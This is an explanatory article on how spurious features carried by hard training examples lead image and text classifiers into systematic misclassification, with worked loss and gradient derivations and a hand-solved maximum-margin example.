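# How spurious features in hard training examples come to cause systematic misclassification

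## Spurious features, hard examples and how a classifier is trained

An image classifier can misclassify almost every picture of one class because a few training pictures of another class contain an irrelevant mark. The effect depends largely on which pictures contain the mark. In *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, Mulchandani and Kim (2025) drew a line on 100 training images. The network misclassified almost every picture of the other class when those 100 images were hard for it, but almost none when they were easy.

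A classifier assigns an input to one of several classes, for example a photograph to "cow" or "camel". Most image classifiers are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights, often millions of them. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs match the labels that people gave a set of training examples. Because the procedure is given only the labels and not the reasons for them, the network can learn any pattern that helps predict the labels, including patterns that hold in the training set only by accident.

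### Core and spurious features

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) illustrates the problem with cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network can reach a low training error by classifying the background. It then misclassifies a cow on a beach. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) points out that background colour is an easy signal and that relying on it barely raises the training loss.

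In this example, the animal's shape is the core feature, because it defines the class and every example of the class has it. Grass is a spurious feature, which means it correlates with a label in the training data but is irrelevant to the task. A shortcut is a decision rule the network learns that uses a spurious feature, such as "green means cow". A carrier is a training example that contains the spurious feature, such as a cow on grass. An exception is a training example that contradicts the shortcut, such as a camel on grass.

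Researchers have not settled on one formal definition of a shortcut feature, according to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026). The usage here follows Mulchandani and Kim, who define the core feature as present in all examples of a class. This is an idealisation, because the core feature can be present but faint, as in a photograph of a cow from behind, far off and in fog.

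### The loss and its gradient

For each input the network computes one number per class, called a logit and written z. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The label is a list y with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class. Cross-entropy, the usual penalty for one example, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct class c:

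L = −Σ_k y_k log p_k = −log p_c

The loss on an example is 0.105 when the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, 1.204 when it gives 0.3, and zero when it gives 1. Standard training minimises the average of this loss over all training examples, usually with a small added penalty on large weights (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024, *The Pitfalls of Memorization*).

Gradient descent lowers the average loss in many small steps. The gradient measures how fast the loss rises as each weight increases, and each step moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In practice, each step estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, which is why the method is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). One pass through the training set is called an epoch.

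How hard one example pulls follows from a short calculation. Putting the softmax formula into the loss gives

L = −z_c + log Σ_j exp(z_j)

The first term changes only with the correct logit, so its derivative with respect to z_k is −y_k. The derivative of the second term is exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j), which is p_k again. Together:

∂L/∂z_k = p_k − y_k

The gradient with respect to the logits is the predicted probabilities minus the true label. For the correct class its size is 1 − p_c, called the residual, which is the gap between the probability the network gives the correct label and 1. In a two-class task, if the network gives the correct class 0.9, the gradient on the two logits is (−0.1, 0.1). If it gives the correct class 0.3, the gradient is (−0.7, 0.7), seven times as large. At 0.999, the residual is 0.001. Late in training, when the network fits most examples well, the poorly fitted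 ones can therefore supply much of the gradient, and over a whole run this can determine which features the network retains.

*Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite, 2021) adds two qualifications. An example's effect on the weights is its output error multiplied by the sensitivity of the logits to those weights, so two examples with equal residuals can move the weights by different amounts. Gradients from different examples can also cancel, so the size of an example's gradient sets only an upper limit on its influence. Cancellation is one reason to expect a mark shared by many examples to matter. *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), a survey, explains that networks learn common patterns early because noisy examples pull the weights in inconsistent directions, while patterns shared within a class pull consistently. A hundred unusual photographs may have little in common,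 but if they all have the same label and the same line across them, they pull the weights that respond to the line in the same direction, and the effects add up.

### What makes an example hard

A hard example is a training example on which the network still has a large error after some training. Paul and colleagues measure this with the EL2N score, which is the length of the vector p − y a few epochs into training, averaged over networks with different random starting weights. The length is √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.14, for the two-class example at 0.9, and √(0.7² + 0.7²), or about 0.99, for the example at 0.3. The score is always √2 times the residual when there are two classes, but with more classes it also depends on how the network splits the remaining probability among the wrong ones. If the correct class gets 0.3 and two wrong classes get 0.35 each, the residual is still 0.7 but the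 score falls to about 0.86.

*An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues, 2018) tracks each example throughout training instead. A forgetting event occurs when the network misclassifies an example it had previously classified correctly. An image classified right, wrong, right, right, wrong has two forgetting events. Toneva and colleagues checked each example only when it came up in a batch, so their counts are lower bounds. They ranked examples that the network never got right as the most forgotten. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 91.7% of the training images had no forgetting events in any of five runs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the figure was 31.3%. The counts had an average correlation of 0.89 between runs, so they reflect the data far more than chance differences between runs. Paul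 and colleagues found that examples with high EL2N scores also tend to have more forgetting events.

An image can be hard for several reasons, and neither score shows which one applies. Some images are atypical. The highest-scoring images that Paul and colleagues inspected included outliers, odd angles and unusual backgrounds. Others are ambiguous, such as a truck on a brown background that was among the most forgotten images in CIFAR-10. Some barely show the core feature, and some have the wrong label. When Toneva and colleagues changed 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels at random, the networks learned none of the mislabelled images without forgetting them at least once. Freese and Theunissen (2026), in *Data Pruning*, found that mislabelled examples were concentrated among the hardest examples under both scores, and that accuracy on noisy data improved when the hardest examples were removed first.

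What a network forgets in later training can distinguish some of these causes. *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (2022) studies a network that first fits one part of the data perfectly and then trains only on another part. In a simplified model, the network forgets mislabelled examples from the first part quickly and rare ones more slowly, but retains examples that are merely complex.

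A shortcut can make an example hard. EL2N was better than chance at identifying examples that conflict with a spurious correlation on all five datasets where Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*. A photo of a camel on grass may show the camel clearly and still score as hard, because the network already treats grass as evidence for "cow". Conversely, a strong spurious feature lowers the error on images that contain it, so an image with a faint core feature can look easy. Mulchandani and Kim therefore scored the images before adding the line in their experiment.

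### Memorisation and simplicity bias

A network can reduce its error on a hard example that carries a spurious feature by getting better at using the core feature, by relying on the spurious feature, or by memorising the example. Memorising means fitting the example through details peculiar to it rather than through a pattern it shares with others. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) measures memorisation as the probability that a network labels the example correctly after training with it, minus the probability that it does so after training on the same data without it. If these probabilities are 95% and 20%, the memorisation score is 0.75.

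Feldman and Zhang estimated these scores by training thousands of networks on random subsets of the data. In ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, about 32% of the training examples scored 0.3 or more. Removing those examples lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for a random set of the same size, so memorisation can be useful. Some memorised images are the only training examples of a rare kind, although others are outliers or have wrong labels. Memorisation is also distinct from difficulty. Paul and colleagues found no correlation between memorisation scores and either EL2N or forgetting. An image may be hard after ten epochs and become easy later because the network has learned the relevant pattern from other images.

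*A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) reported, from experiments with real and random data, that networks tend to learn simple, shared patterns before they memorise. Bayat and colleagues describe how this order can keep a network relying on a shortcut. The network first learns the shortcut, which fits most examples, and then memorises the exceptions. The training loss is then near zero, so almost no gradient remains to strengthen the core feature.

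Simplicity bias is the tendency to learn simple features first, and sometimes to use nothing else. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) define a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to make the best use of it. They also built images by stacking an MNIST digit on a CIFAR-10 photograph, a zero with a car or a one with a truck, so that either half was enough to predict the label. The networks used only the digit, since shuffling the digits among the images reduced their accuracy to chance while shuffling the photographs made no difference.

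LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved a result of this kind for a small two-layer network. The correct label depends on whether two coordinates of the input differ, while a third, spurious coordinate agrees with the label in all but a minority of examples, the exceptions. The network learns the spurious coordinate first, and exponentially fast. When exceptions make up a vanishing share of the data, accuracy tends to 100% on the ordinary examples and to zero on the exceptions. For a fixed share of exceptions, they have only preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the correct rule, without losing the spurious feature.

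The amount of training data also affects which rule a classifier learns. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels, counting both the length of the rule and the bits needed to correct its errors. In an invented example, a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and another 0.1 bits per example to correct, while the correct rule takes 1,000 bits and needs no corrections. The shortcut gives the shorter total description up to 9,000 examples, and the correct rule does beyond that.

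It is less clear what the bias favours. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for a science of training dynamics, raises the possibility that networks favour frequent patterns and that simple patterns merely happen to be frequent. The training method also matters. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) shows in a simplified setting that one alternative to ordinary gradient descent does not build up its solution gradually from simple to complex. A mark on a handful of images is simple but rare, so a preference for frequent patterns would not explain why a network learns it, though large residuals on the images that carry it might.

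### Two measures of harm

The spurious misclassification rate is the share of test examples from one class, all containing another class's spurious feature, that the model assigns to that other class. A group is a combination of class and spurious feature, and worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. The table gives invented results for a network that classifies images as cows, camels or horses, with 100 test images in each group shown.

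| Group | Called cow | Called camel | Called horse | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 97 | 1 | 2 | 97% |
| Cow on sand | 72 | 20 | 8 | 72% |
| Camel on sand | 2 | 96 | 2 | 96% |
| Camel on grass | 35 | 40 | 25 | 40% |

Worst-group accuracy over these four groups is 40%, which is the accuracy for camels on grass. The spurious misclassification rate for grass is 35%, which excludes the 25 camels misclassified as horses because those errors do not follow the shortcut. In a task with only two classes, every misclassified camel is labelled "cow", so the rate is 100% minus the accuracy of that group. Mulchandani and Kim prefer the rate for tasks with many classes because low accuracy in a group can also come from a network that never learned the class properly.

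Average accuracy can hide the problem. If cows and camels are equally common and 95% of each appear on their usual background, the network in the table scores about 94.5% overall. Both measures also need a baseline from a network trained without the carriers, since any network may misclassify some camels on grass as cows.

### Accidental features and planted triggers

Grass can end up behind cows in a dataset without anyone intending it, but an attacker can also create a similar association deliberately. A poisoned example is a training example that someone has deliberately altered to change what the model learns. A trigger is the pattern added to poisoned examples that later causes the model to give the attacker's chosen output. For example, an attacker might paste a small yellow square on fifty photographs of camels, label them "cow" and put them where a dataset builder will collect them.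 The attack success rate is the share of test inputs containing the trigger that receive the attacker's chosen output. It is defined much like the spurious misclassification rate, with the yellow square in place of the grass.

The US standards agency NIST's taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) classifies attacks by the stage of a system's life cycle and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Poisoning attacks belong to the training stage. Apostol Vassilev, who co-wrote the taxonomy, said in slides on the subject that an attacker needs to poison only about 0.001% of the data.

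Shah and colleagues link the two phenomena directly, saying that trigger-based backdoor attacks exploit the same tendency of networks to learn spurious features. The gradient p − y is the same whether a pattern entered the training data by accident or by design, but an attacker chooses the pattern, the examples that carry it and sometimes their label. A false label alone can make an example hard. A network that already recognises camels gives a camel labelled "cow" a low probability of being a cow, so the residual is close to 1 from the start, and the yellow square is the only feature that all fifty photographs share.

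## A line drawn on 100 CIFAR-10 images

Mulchandani and Kim tested whether all carriers contribute equally to a shortcut. If a network learns the line just because it is simple, which images contain it should not matter, because a line is as simple on a clear photograph of a frog as on a blurred one. If a network instead learns whatever reduces its remaining error, carriers whose core feature is hard to learn should contribute more, because the network still has more error on them. The experiment keeps the line and the number of carriers fixed and changes only which images carry the line.

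### Set-up

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, with 5,000 in each of ten classes. Mulchandani and Kim first trained a ResNet20, a small 20-layer image network, on the unaltered photographs. After the tenth epoch, they recorded the length of p − y for every image, on which the EL2N score is based. They then took one class, which they call c1, and drew a line on either its 100 easiest or its 100 hardest images. They trained a new ResNet20 on each altered dataset. The 100 altered images made up 2% of c1 and 0.2% of the training set, and no training image in any other class had the line.

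The line is a vertical strip of pixels down the middle of the image, set to the maximum value, 255, in the first of the three colour channels. A strip one pixel wide changes 32 of the 3,072 numbers that make up an image. The line came in three sizes, S1, S2 and S3, from the smallest area to the largest. Networks learn a feature more easily when it covers more of the image, so S1 is the hardest to learn and S3 the easiest.

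Training lasted 160 epochs, with batches of 64 images and a small penalty on large weights. At that batch size, only about one batch in eight contained a carrier. The learning rate, which scales each update to the weights, started at 0.1 and dropped to 0.01 at epoch 80 and to 0.001 at epoch 120.

They then drew the same line on every test image of a second class, c2, and counted how many the network assigned to c1. Apart from the line, these are ordinary photographs, and most show the core feature of c2 clearly. A high spurious misclassification rate therefore means the line outweighs good evidence for the correct class.

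Scoring the images before adding the line avoided a distortion that Mulchandani and Kim measured in a separate test. In that test, they added lines to randomly chosen images before scoring them. When the line was a much stronger signal than the core feature, almost all of these images fell in the easier half of the ranking, including those whose core feature was hard. When the line was only slightly stronger, they were spread evenly. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, found a similar shift in Waterbirds, a dataset of birds on land or water backgrounds. The EL2N scores of the two birds they show changed considerably when they removed the backgrounds from the dataset. Fazla and Hashemi also proved, for a simplified model with a strong spurious feature, that the early loss is below log 2 (the loss of an even guess between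 two classes) for examples that follow the shortcut and above log 2 for exceptions, however easy or hard the core feature is.

### Which carriers cause the errors

The spurious misclassification rate ended close to zero with easy carriers, even for the largest line. It was far higher with hard carriers at all three line sizes, and the network assigned almost 100% of the c2 test images to c1.

A preference for simple features cannot explain this difference on its own, because both conditions added the same line to the same number of images with the same label. Line size does change how simple the feature is, but it mattered much less than the choice of images. Adding the largest line to easy images did almost no harm, while adding the smallest line to hard images did a great deal.

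Mulchandani and Kim then repeated the test with sets of 100 carriers of intermediate difficulty. The spurious misclassification rate rose faster than linearly with difficulty, so carriers halfway along the scale caused fewer than half as many errors as the hardest ones, and most of the harm came from the hard end. The exact shape of the curve deserves less weight than its direction, because equal steps in an image's rank need not be equal steps in its residual. If a few of the hardest images have much larger residuals than the rest, a plot against rank would bend upwards even if harm were proportional to the residual.

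When the line was added to a random mixture of easy and hard images, the rate was 58.0% with the much stronger line and 13.76% with the slightly stronger one. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 100-image test because the signal strengths differ, but they show that the line can do harm even when the images are chosen at random, as a random selection will usually include some hard ones.

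### When the network relies on the line

The two networks began similarly. With easy carriers, the network learned the line within the first couple of epochs, and the spurious misclassification rate was high during the first half of training but fell to almost zero in the second half. With hard carriers, the rate stayed level or rose in the second half.

The difficulty of the carriers therefore affects whether the network keeps the shortcut more than whether it learns it. At epoch 40 both networks relied on the line, so a test at that point could have suggested that easy carriers are as dangerous as hard ones. The networks probably differ later because hard carriers still have large residuals, so they keep driving updates to the weights that respond to the line.

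It is less obvious why reliance on the line falls at all when the images carrying it are easy. Every training image with the line belongs to c1, so a network could treat the line as certain proof of c1 without increasing its training loss. The penalty on large weights could shrink a connection that the gradient no longer maintains, but its effect per step is proportional to the learning rate. It therefore became ten times weaker when the learning rate dropped at epoch 80, just when reliance was falling.

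The core features may instead have become strong enough to outweigh the line. Suppose that early in training the line adds 3 to the logit for c1 and the shape of a c2 animal adds 2 to the logit for c2, so the network chooses c1. If the shape later adds 8 and the line still adds 3, the network chooses c2, although its response to the line hasn't changed. Mulchandani and Kim describe the network as learning to ignore the line, but the misclassification rate alone can't show whether the network has lost that feature or still responds to it but gives the core features more weight. Testing the network on blank images with only a line would help to show which happened. The difference would matter for c2 images with a faint core feature, where the line could still decide the answer if the network responds to it.

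### The word "never" in sentence pairs

Mulchandani and Kim repeated the comparison with text, using MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or is neutral. In the original data, words such as "never" are much more common in contradictions, so a classifier can use them as a shortcut.

The researchers removed every training example with a negation word, which left 191,504 examples, 57,498 of them contradictions. They scored the difficulty of these examples after the fifth epoch of training, then added "never" to the end of either the 100 easiest or the 100 hardest contradictions. These 100 examples made up 0.17% of their class and about 0.05% of the training set, a quarter of the share in the image experiment. The classifier was BERT, a language model already trained on a large amount of general text. At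 test time, the researchers added "never" to examples from the neutral and entailed classes and measured worst-group accuracy.

| Training data | Worst-group accuracy with "never" added at test time |
|---|---|
| No spurious feature | 67.42% |
| "Never" on the 100 easiest contradictions | 55.22% |
| "Never" on the 100 hardest contradictions | 1.04% |

Hard carriers lowered accuracy by about 66 percentage points and easy ones by about 12. Random guessing among three labels would give about 33% accuracy, so at 1.04% the classifier must have been systematically misclassifying the examples, presumably as "contradiction".

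Easy examples containing the spurious feature did more harm here than in the image experiment, where the rate was close to zero. One possible reason is that "never" is not wholly irrelevant, since it can change a sentence's meaning and BERT had already been trained on many sentences containing it. The 67.42% baseline partly accounts for this because it comes from a classifier whose training data had no negation words. But the word's existing meaning may still have made the shortcut easier to learn from 100 examples. A meaningless string of letters would be more comparable to the line than "never" is.

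The replication still adds a good deal because the gap between easy and hard carriers is again very large with a different kind of data and a different type of network, which starts from pre-trained weights. It also uses a different learning-rate schedule, which matters for interpreting the image experiment.

### The learning rate falls at the halfway point

In the image experiment, the learning rate fell tenfold at epoch 80, when the second half of training began, so any change between the two halves could come from longer training, smaller steps or both. The second half also accounts for only about 5% of the learning rate summed over all epochs.

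In *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate*, Li, Wei and Ma (2019) added a 7-by-7-pixel patch to CIFAR-10 images. The patch indicated the class, but patches for different classes were hard to separate because they were all the same random pattern with a small change for each class. About 20% of the training images had no patch, 16% showed only a patch, and 64% showed both a patch and a photograph.

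One network trained at a learning rate of 0.1, lowered to 0.004 at epoch 30, and another trained at 0.004 throughout. The low-rate network learned the patch very quickly, while the other learned it only after the rate dropped. After 60 epochs, the low-rate network classified 69.89% of clean photographs correctly, compared with 87.61% for the other. A network trained at the low rate on only 10,000 clean photographs reached about 65%, and one trained on all the clean photographs reached about 83%. The patch had apparently kept the low-rate network from learning much else from the photographs that carried it.

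This experiment shows that a drop in the learning rate can make a network start relying on an artificial mark. The rise in the second half with hard carriers could have a similar cause. At a rate of 0.1, the steps may have been too large and noisy for the network to fit the hardest images, and once the rate dropped it could fit them by using the line. *How Does Learning Rate Decay Help Modern Neural Networks?* (2019) supports this reading. It concludes that a high initial rate keeps a network from memorising noisy data and that lowering the rate helps it learn complex patterns. Better learning of complex patterns could also explain the fall with easy carriers, if the smaller steps let the network refine its core features until they outweighed the line.

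The line is only partly analogous to the patch. Li and colleagues designed their patch to be hard to fit, whereas the line was simple enough for the network to learn within a couple of epochs at the high learning rate. The patch also appeared in every class and on most of the training images, while the line appeared on 100 images of one class.

Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, found that higher learning rates reduced reliance on spurious features across several datasets and types of network. They kept the rate constant in most runs, so the results compare whole runs at different rates and do not depend on when the rate drops. In most of their training examples, a spurious feature agreed with the label. In the artificial datasets, between 2.5% and 10% of examples were exceptions.

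Their explanation is that high learning rates make the logits grow quickly. Suppose a two-class network follows the shortcut, and the logit for the class it predicts exceeds the other by k. The loss is log(1 + e^(−k)) on an ordinary example and log(1 + e^k) on an exception. When k is 1, the losses are 0.31 and 1.31, and if one example in ten is an exception, the exceptions account for 32% of the total loss. When k is 5, the losses are 0.007 and 5.01, and the exceptions account for 99%. The gradient then pushes the network strongly away from the shortcut. At a low learning rate the push is weaker, and the network can keep the shortcut while it memorises the exceptions.

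That explanation cannot account for the drop in reliance on the line when it was drawn on easy images, because no training images in that experiment contradicted the line. Barsbey and colleagues associate lower learning rates with more reliance on spurious features, whereas reliance on the line fell after the learning rate was lowered. The effect of a learning rate evidently depends on which examples contain the feature and whether other examples contradict it.

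The confound does not undermine the main comparison. Both networks had the same learning-rate schedule, so the drop at epoch 80 cannot by itself explain why one ended near 0% and the other near 100%. The difference must involve the carriers, perhaps in combination with the drop. The text experiment supports this, because its learning rate fell steadily from the start. In Mulchandani and Kim's experiment with eyeglasses in CelebA, a collection of face photographs, the rate was constant and removing the hard carriers still improved accuracy. But both results are for finished models, so they don't show when the network gains or loses the shortcut.

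The evidence that carrier difficulty has an effect is therefore stronger than the evidence that training time does. Two more runs would help separate the effect of training time from that of the learning rate, one with the learning rate drop moved to epoch 40 and one with the rate kept at 0.1. If reliance on easy carriers began to fall at epoch 40 in the first run and never fell in the second, the learning rate would be the main cause of the timing. If it began to fall at about the same epoch in both, the length of training would be the better explanation.

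### What the hardest images may contain

A "hard core feature" suggests an animal that is small, dim or partly hidden. Mulchandani and Kim estimated this difficulty from the error on the whole image, reasoning that ordinary CIFAR-10 has no significant spurious cues. That is only approximately true. Barsbey and colleagues found that networks trained on CIFAR-10 at low learning rates relied more on backgrounds and surface texture than networks trained at high rates, which tended to use the outlines of objects. Some of the hardest images may therefore be hard because of their backgrounds, as with the camel on grass.

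Mislabelled images are a more serious concern. In NC State's press release about the research, *New Technique Overcomes Spurious Correlations Problem in AI*, Kim described a hypothesis that the most difficult samples "can be noisy and ambiguous" and push a network towards irrelevant information. Paul and colleagues found label noise among the highest-scoring images in CIFAR-10. When they trained on 40% of the dataset, taken from different ranges of scores, the best range left out about 500 of the highest-scoring images. If those were spread evenly over the ten classes, each class would have 50, half the number of hard images that carried the line in the line experiment.

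A network could learn something different from a mislabelled image with the line than from a dim one. Suppose c1 is "dog" and c2 is "cat". A dim photograph of a dog gives weak evidence for any class, and the line can provide the missing evidence. A clear photograph of a cat labelled "dog" gives strong evidence for "cat", so the network can use the line to fit the label only by giving it more weight than a clearly visible cat. The test also puts the line on clearly visible cats, so a few mislabelled images might cause the near-total misclassification more directly than many dim ones. In that case, the experiment would be closer to data poisoning with false labels than to an accidental mark on correctly labelled pictures.

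The difficulty curve leaves open how much of the effect comes from wrong labels. Harm rose across the range, including in the middle sets, where wrong labels should be rarer, which suggests that difficulty matters even without them. But harm rose most steeply at the hard end, where wrong labels are most likely. Mulchandani and Kim do not report how many of the 100 hardest images had wrong labels. Checking 100 images by eye would take little time, and repeating the experiment with the mislabelled ones replaced would show how much of the effect depends on them. The same check would be useful for the text experiment, where a sentence pair can score as hard because the annotators chose a doubtful label.

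The scoring procedure is a smaller problem. Mulchandani and Kim describe scoring with one ResNet20, while Paul and colleagues averaged EL2N scores over ten training runs and found that scores from a single network worked less well for choosing which data to remove. Random ranking errors would put some easier images among the hard carriers and some harder ones among the easy carriers. That would usually make the two conditions more alike, so these errors are unlikely to have produced such a large gap.

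### Runs, class pairs and replication

Mulchandani and Kim do not state which classes they used as c1 and c2, how many pairs they tried, or how many times they trained each network from new random weights. They give error margins for their pruning results on two standard benchmarks, but none for the line experiment. Ordinary variation between runs is unlikely to explain a gap between almost 0% and almost 100%. Chance is more likely to have affected finer details, such as the shape of the difficulty curve and whether the rate rises or stays level late in training.

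The choice of classes could matter more than the random weights. Cats and dogs look alike in small photographs, so the hardest dogs may be those that most resemble cats. A line on those images would be especially useful for separating the two classes, and the network might learn to rely on it even when the animal is shaped like a cat. Ships and frogs have much less in common, so a line on the hardest ships might have less influence on how the network classifies frogs. Results for all 90 ordered pairs of CIFAR-10 classes would show how much the effect depends on similarity between classes.

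ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted the paper as a spotlight in 2025, according to Mulchandani and Kim's slides. No other group appears to have published a replication of the line experiment. Fazla and Hashemi cite the finding as motivation for their own method of selecting training data, but they test that method on other datasets. Mulchandani and Kim have released their code, and a ResNet20 is small by current standards, so other researchers could vary the class pair, the random weights and the timing of the learning-rate drop without much computing power.

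## Why late training follows the hardest examples: a model worked by hand

A linear classifier with two inputs is small enough to solve by hand, and it reproduces the contrast between easy and hard carriers in the line experiment. One input, c, measures how clearly an example shows the core feature. It is positive for one class and negative for the other, and its size is larger for clearer examples. The other input, s, is 1 if the example contains the spurious feature and 0 if it does not. The classifier computes a score

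f = w_c c + w_s s + b

and predicts the positive class when f is above zero. It can adjust only the core weight w_c, the spurious weight w_s and the bias b.

### The pull on the spurious weight

With labels y of +1 and −1, cross-entropy for two classes becomes the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−yf)). The residual is

r = 1 / (1 + e^(yf))

The derivative of the loss with respect to w_s is −y r s. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so each example pushes w_s by an amount proportional to y r s. Examples without the spurious feature contribute nothing. If only positive examples contain it, y and s both equal 1 for every carrier, and the total pull is the sum of the carriers' residuals:

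pull on w_s = Σ r_i, summed over the carriers

Suppose there are 100 carriers. All weights start at zero, so every residual is 0.5 and the pull is 50, whether the carriers are easy or hard. Late in training, easy carriers have residuals of 0.001, so their pull is 0.1. Hard carriers still have residuals of 0.3, so their pull is 30, or 300 times as large. This matches the time course that Mulchandani and Kim observed, in which both networks learned the line early but only the one with hard carriers kept relying on it.

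The core weight separates the two cases because it grows in response to every training example. Suppose a clear carrier has c = 3 and a faint one has c = 0.2, with w_s and b left out for now. When w_c reaches 1, the residual is 0.047 on the clear carrier and 0.450 on the faint one. When w_c reaches 2, the residuals are 0.002 and 0.401. Because the core feature already fits the clear carrier, that example has almost no further effect on w_s, while the faint carrier continues to affect w_s until something other than the core feature fits it.

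The spurious feature can do that, so the pull from hard carriers also shrinks eventually. When w_c and w_s are both 2, the faint carrier's residual is down to 0.083. The pull is 30 while the spurious weight is still growing, and by the time the pull has become small, that weight is already large.

With more than two classes, each class has its own spurious weight, and carriers raise the weight of their own class and lower the weights of the others. Each carrier in class c1 widens the gap between the spurious weights of c1 and c2 by an amount proportional to (1 − p_c1) + p_c2. Suppose the network gives a hard photograph of a dog a probability of 0.3 for "dog". If it gives 0.6 to "cat", the sum is 1.3, but if it gives only 0.02 to "cat", the sum is 0.72. Hard carriers that resemble another class should therefore do the most damage to that class.

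### How a shortcut on easy carriers can fade

Because only one class contains the spurious feature, every term in the sum is positive. The pull can become very small but never negative, so gradient descent on the loss alone never lowers w_s.

The core feature can still outweigh the shortcut. A negative example given the spurious feature is misclassified only when w_s + b is larger than w_c times the size of c, so increasing w_c corrects more of these errors even if w_s and b stay the same. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a classifier with a positive spurious weight and 100% test accuracy.

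Weight decay, the penalty on large weights, can lower the spurious weight w_s. If the penalty adds (λ/2)w_s² to the summed loss, w_s stops changing when λw_s equals the pull. With λ = 10, a pull of 30 holds w_s at 3, and a pull of 0.1 holds it at 0.01. The learning rate affects how fast w_s reaches that level but not the level.

Exceptions would add negative terms. One negative example that contains the spurious feature and has a residual of 0.9 would pull w_s down by 0.9, nine times the combined upward pull of 100 easy carriers with residuals of 0.001 each.

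### The maximum-margin limit

The residual sum describes the pull at one moment. A theorem by Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, describes where the pulls lead if training continues indefinitely. It applies to linearly separable data, meaning that some linear classifier labels every training example correctly. On such data the logistic loss has no minimum at any finite weights, because doubling the weights of a perfect classifier always lowers the loss further. Gradient descent with a small enough learning rate therefore makes the weights grow without limit. Soudry and colleagues proved that after t steps

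w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where ρ(t) grows much more slowly than log t, and for almost all datasets stays bounded. The vector ŵ is the solution to

minimise ‖w‖² subject to y_i f(x_i) ≥ 1 for every training example i

This is the maximum-margin classifier, also known as the hard-margin support vector machine. Its boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. The starting weights do not affect the final direction.

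Late training follows the hardest examples because the residual of a well-fitted example shrinks exponentially, roughly as e^(−yf). Suppose the weights have settled into a direction and only their overall size g still grows, with one example scoring g and another 2g. At g = 10, their residuals are about 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ and 2.1 × 10⁻⁹, so the example nearer the boundary pulls on the weights about 22,000 times as hard. As g increases, almost all of the gradient comes from the examples nearest the boundary, called the support vectors. The weights become a combination of those examples alone, so removing any of the others would leave the limit unchanged.

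The direction of the weights converges very slowly. The loss falls in proportion to 1/t, but for almost all datasets the distance to the maximum-margin direction falls only in proportion to 1/log t. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes late training as the weights growing while slowly rotating towards the maximum-margin solution. Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network, a common type of image network, on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs. Between epoch 400 and epoch 4,000, the training loss fell from 0.002 to 0.00003, while the validation error fell only from 9.1% to 8.9%.

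The theorem also holds for linear classifiers with many classes. For deep networks, Soudry and colleagues proved it only when a single layer is trained, and under restrictive conditions. According to *Position*, Lyu and Li later extended it to homogeneous deep networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a factor multiplies the output by a fixed power of that factor, and reported that margins kept growing on MNIST and CIFAR. The training method may matter too. In a small test by Soudry and colleagues, the popular optimiser Adam did not reach the same solution, although Puli and colleagues cite later proofs that it has a similar tendency.

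### Four examples

Take two positive examples at (c, s) = (3, 0) and (0.2, 1), and two negative examples at (−3, 0) and (−0.2, 0). The carrier is the positive example with the faint core feature. The maximum-margin classifier has to satisfy four conditions:

3w_c + b ≥ 1
0.2w_c + w_s + b ≥ 1
3w_c − b ≥ 1
0.2w_c − b ≥ 1

The two faint examples decide the answer. Setting their conditions to exactly 1 gives b = 0.2w_c − 1 and w_s = 2 − 0.4w_c. What remains is to minimise

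w_c² + (2 − 0.4w_c)²

which is smallest at w_c = 1.6/2.32, or about 0.69. The spurious weight is then 1.72 and the bias −0.86, and the two clear examples meet their conditions with room to spare. If a negative example now receives the spurious feature, its score is 0.69c + 0.86, which is positive whenever c is above −1.25. The classifier therefore mislabels the faint negative example at −0.2, and would mislabel one six times as clear.

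If the spurious feature is moved to the clear positive example, the positives become (3, 1) and (0.2, 0). The faint positive and the faint negative both have s = 0, so only the core weight can separate them. Their conditions, 0.2w_c + b ≥ 1 and 0.2w_c − b ≥ 1, add up to 0.4w_c ≥ 2. The solution has a core weight of 5, and the spurious weight and bias are both zero. The same number of examples carry the spurious feature, at the same strength as before, but the classifier now does not use it.

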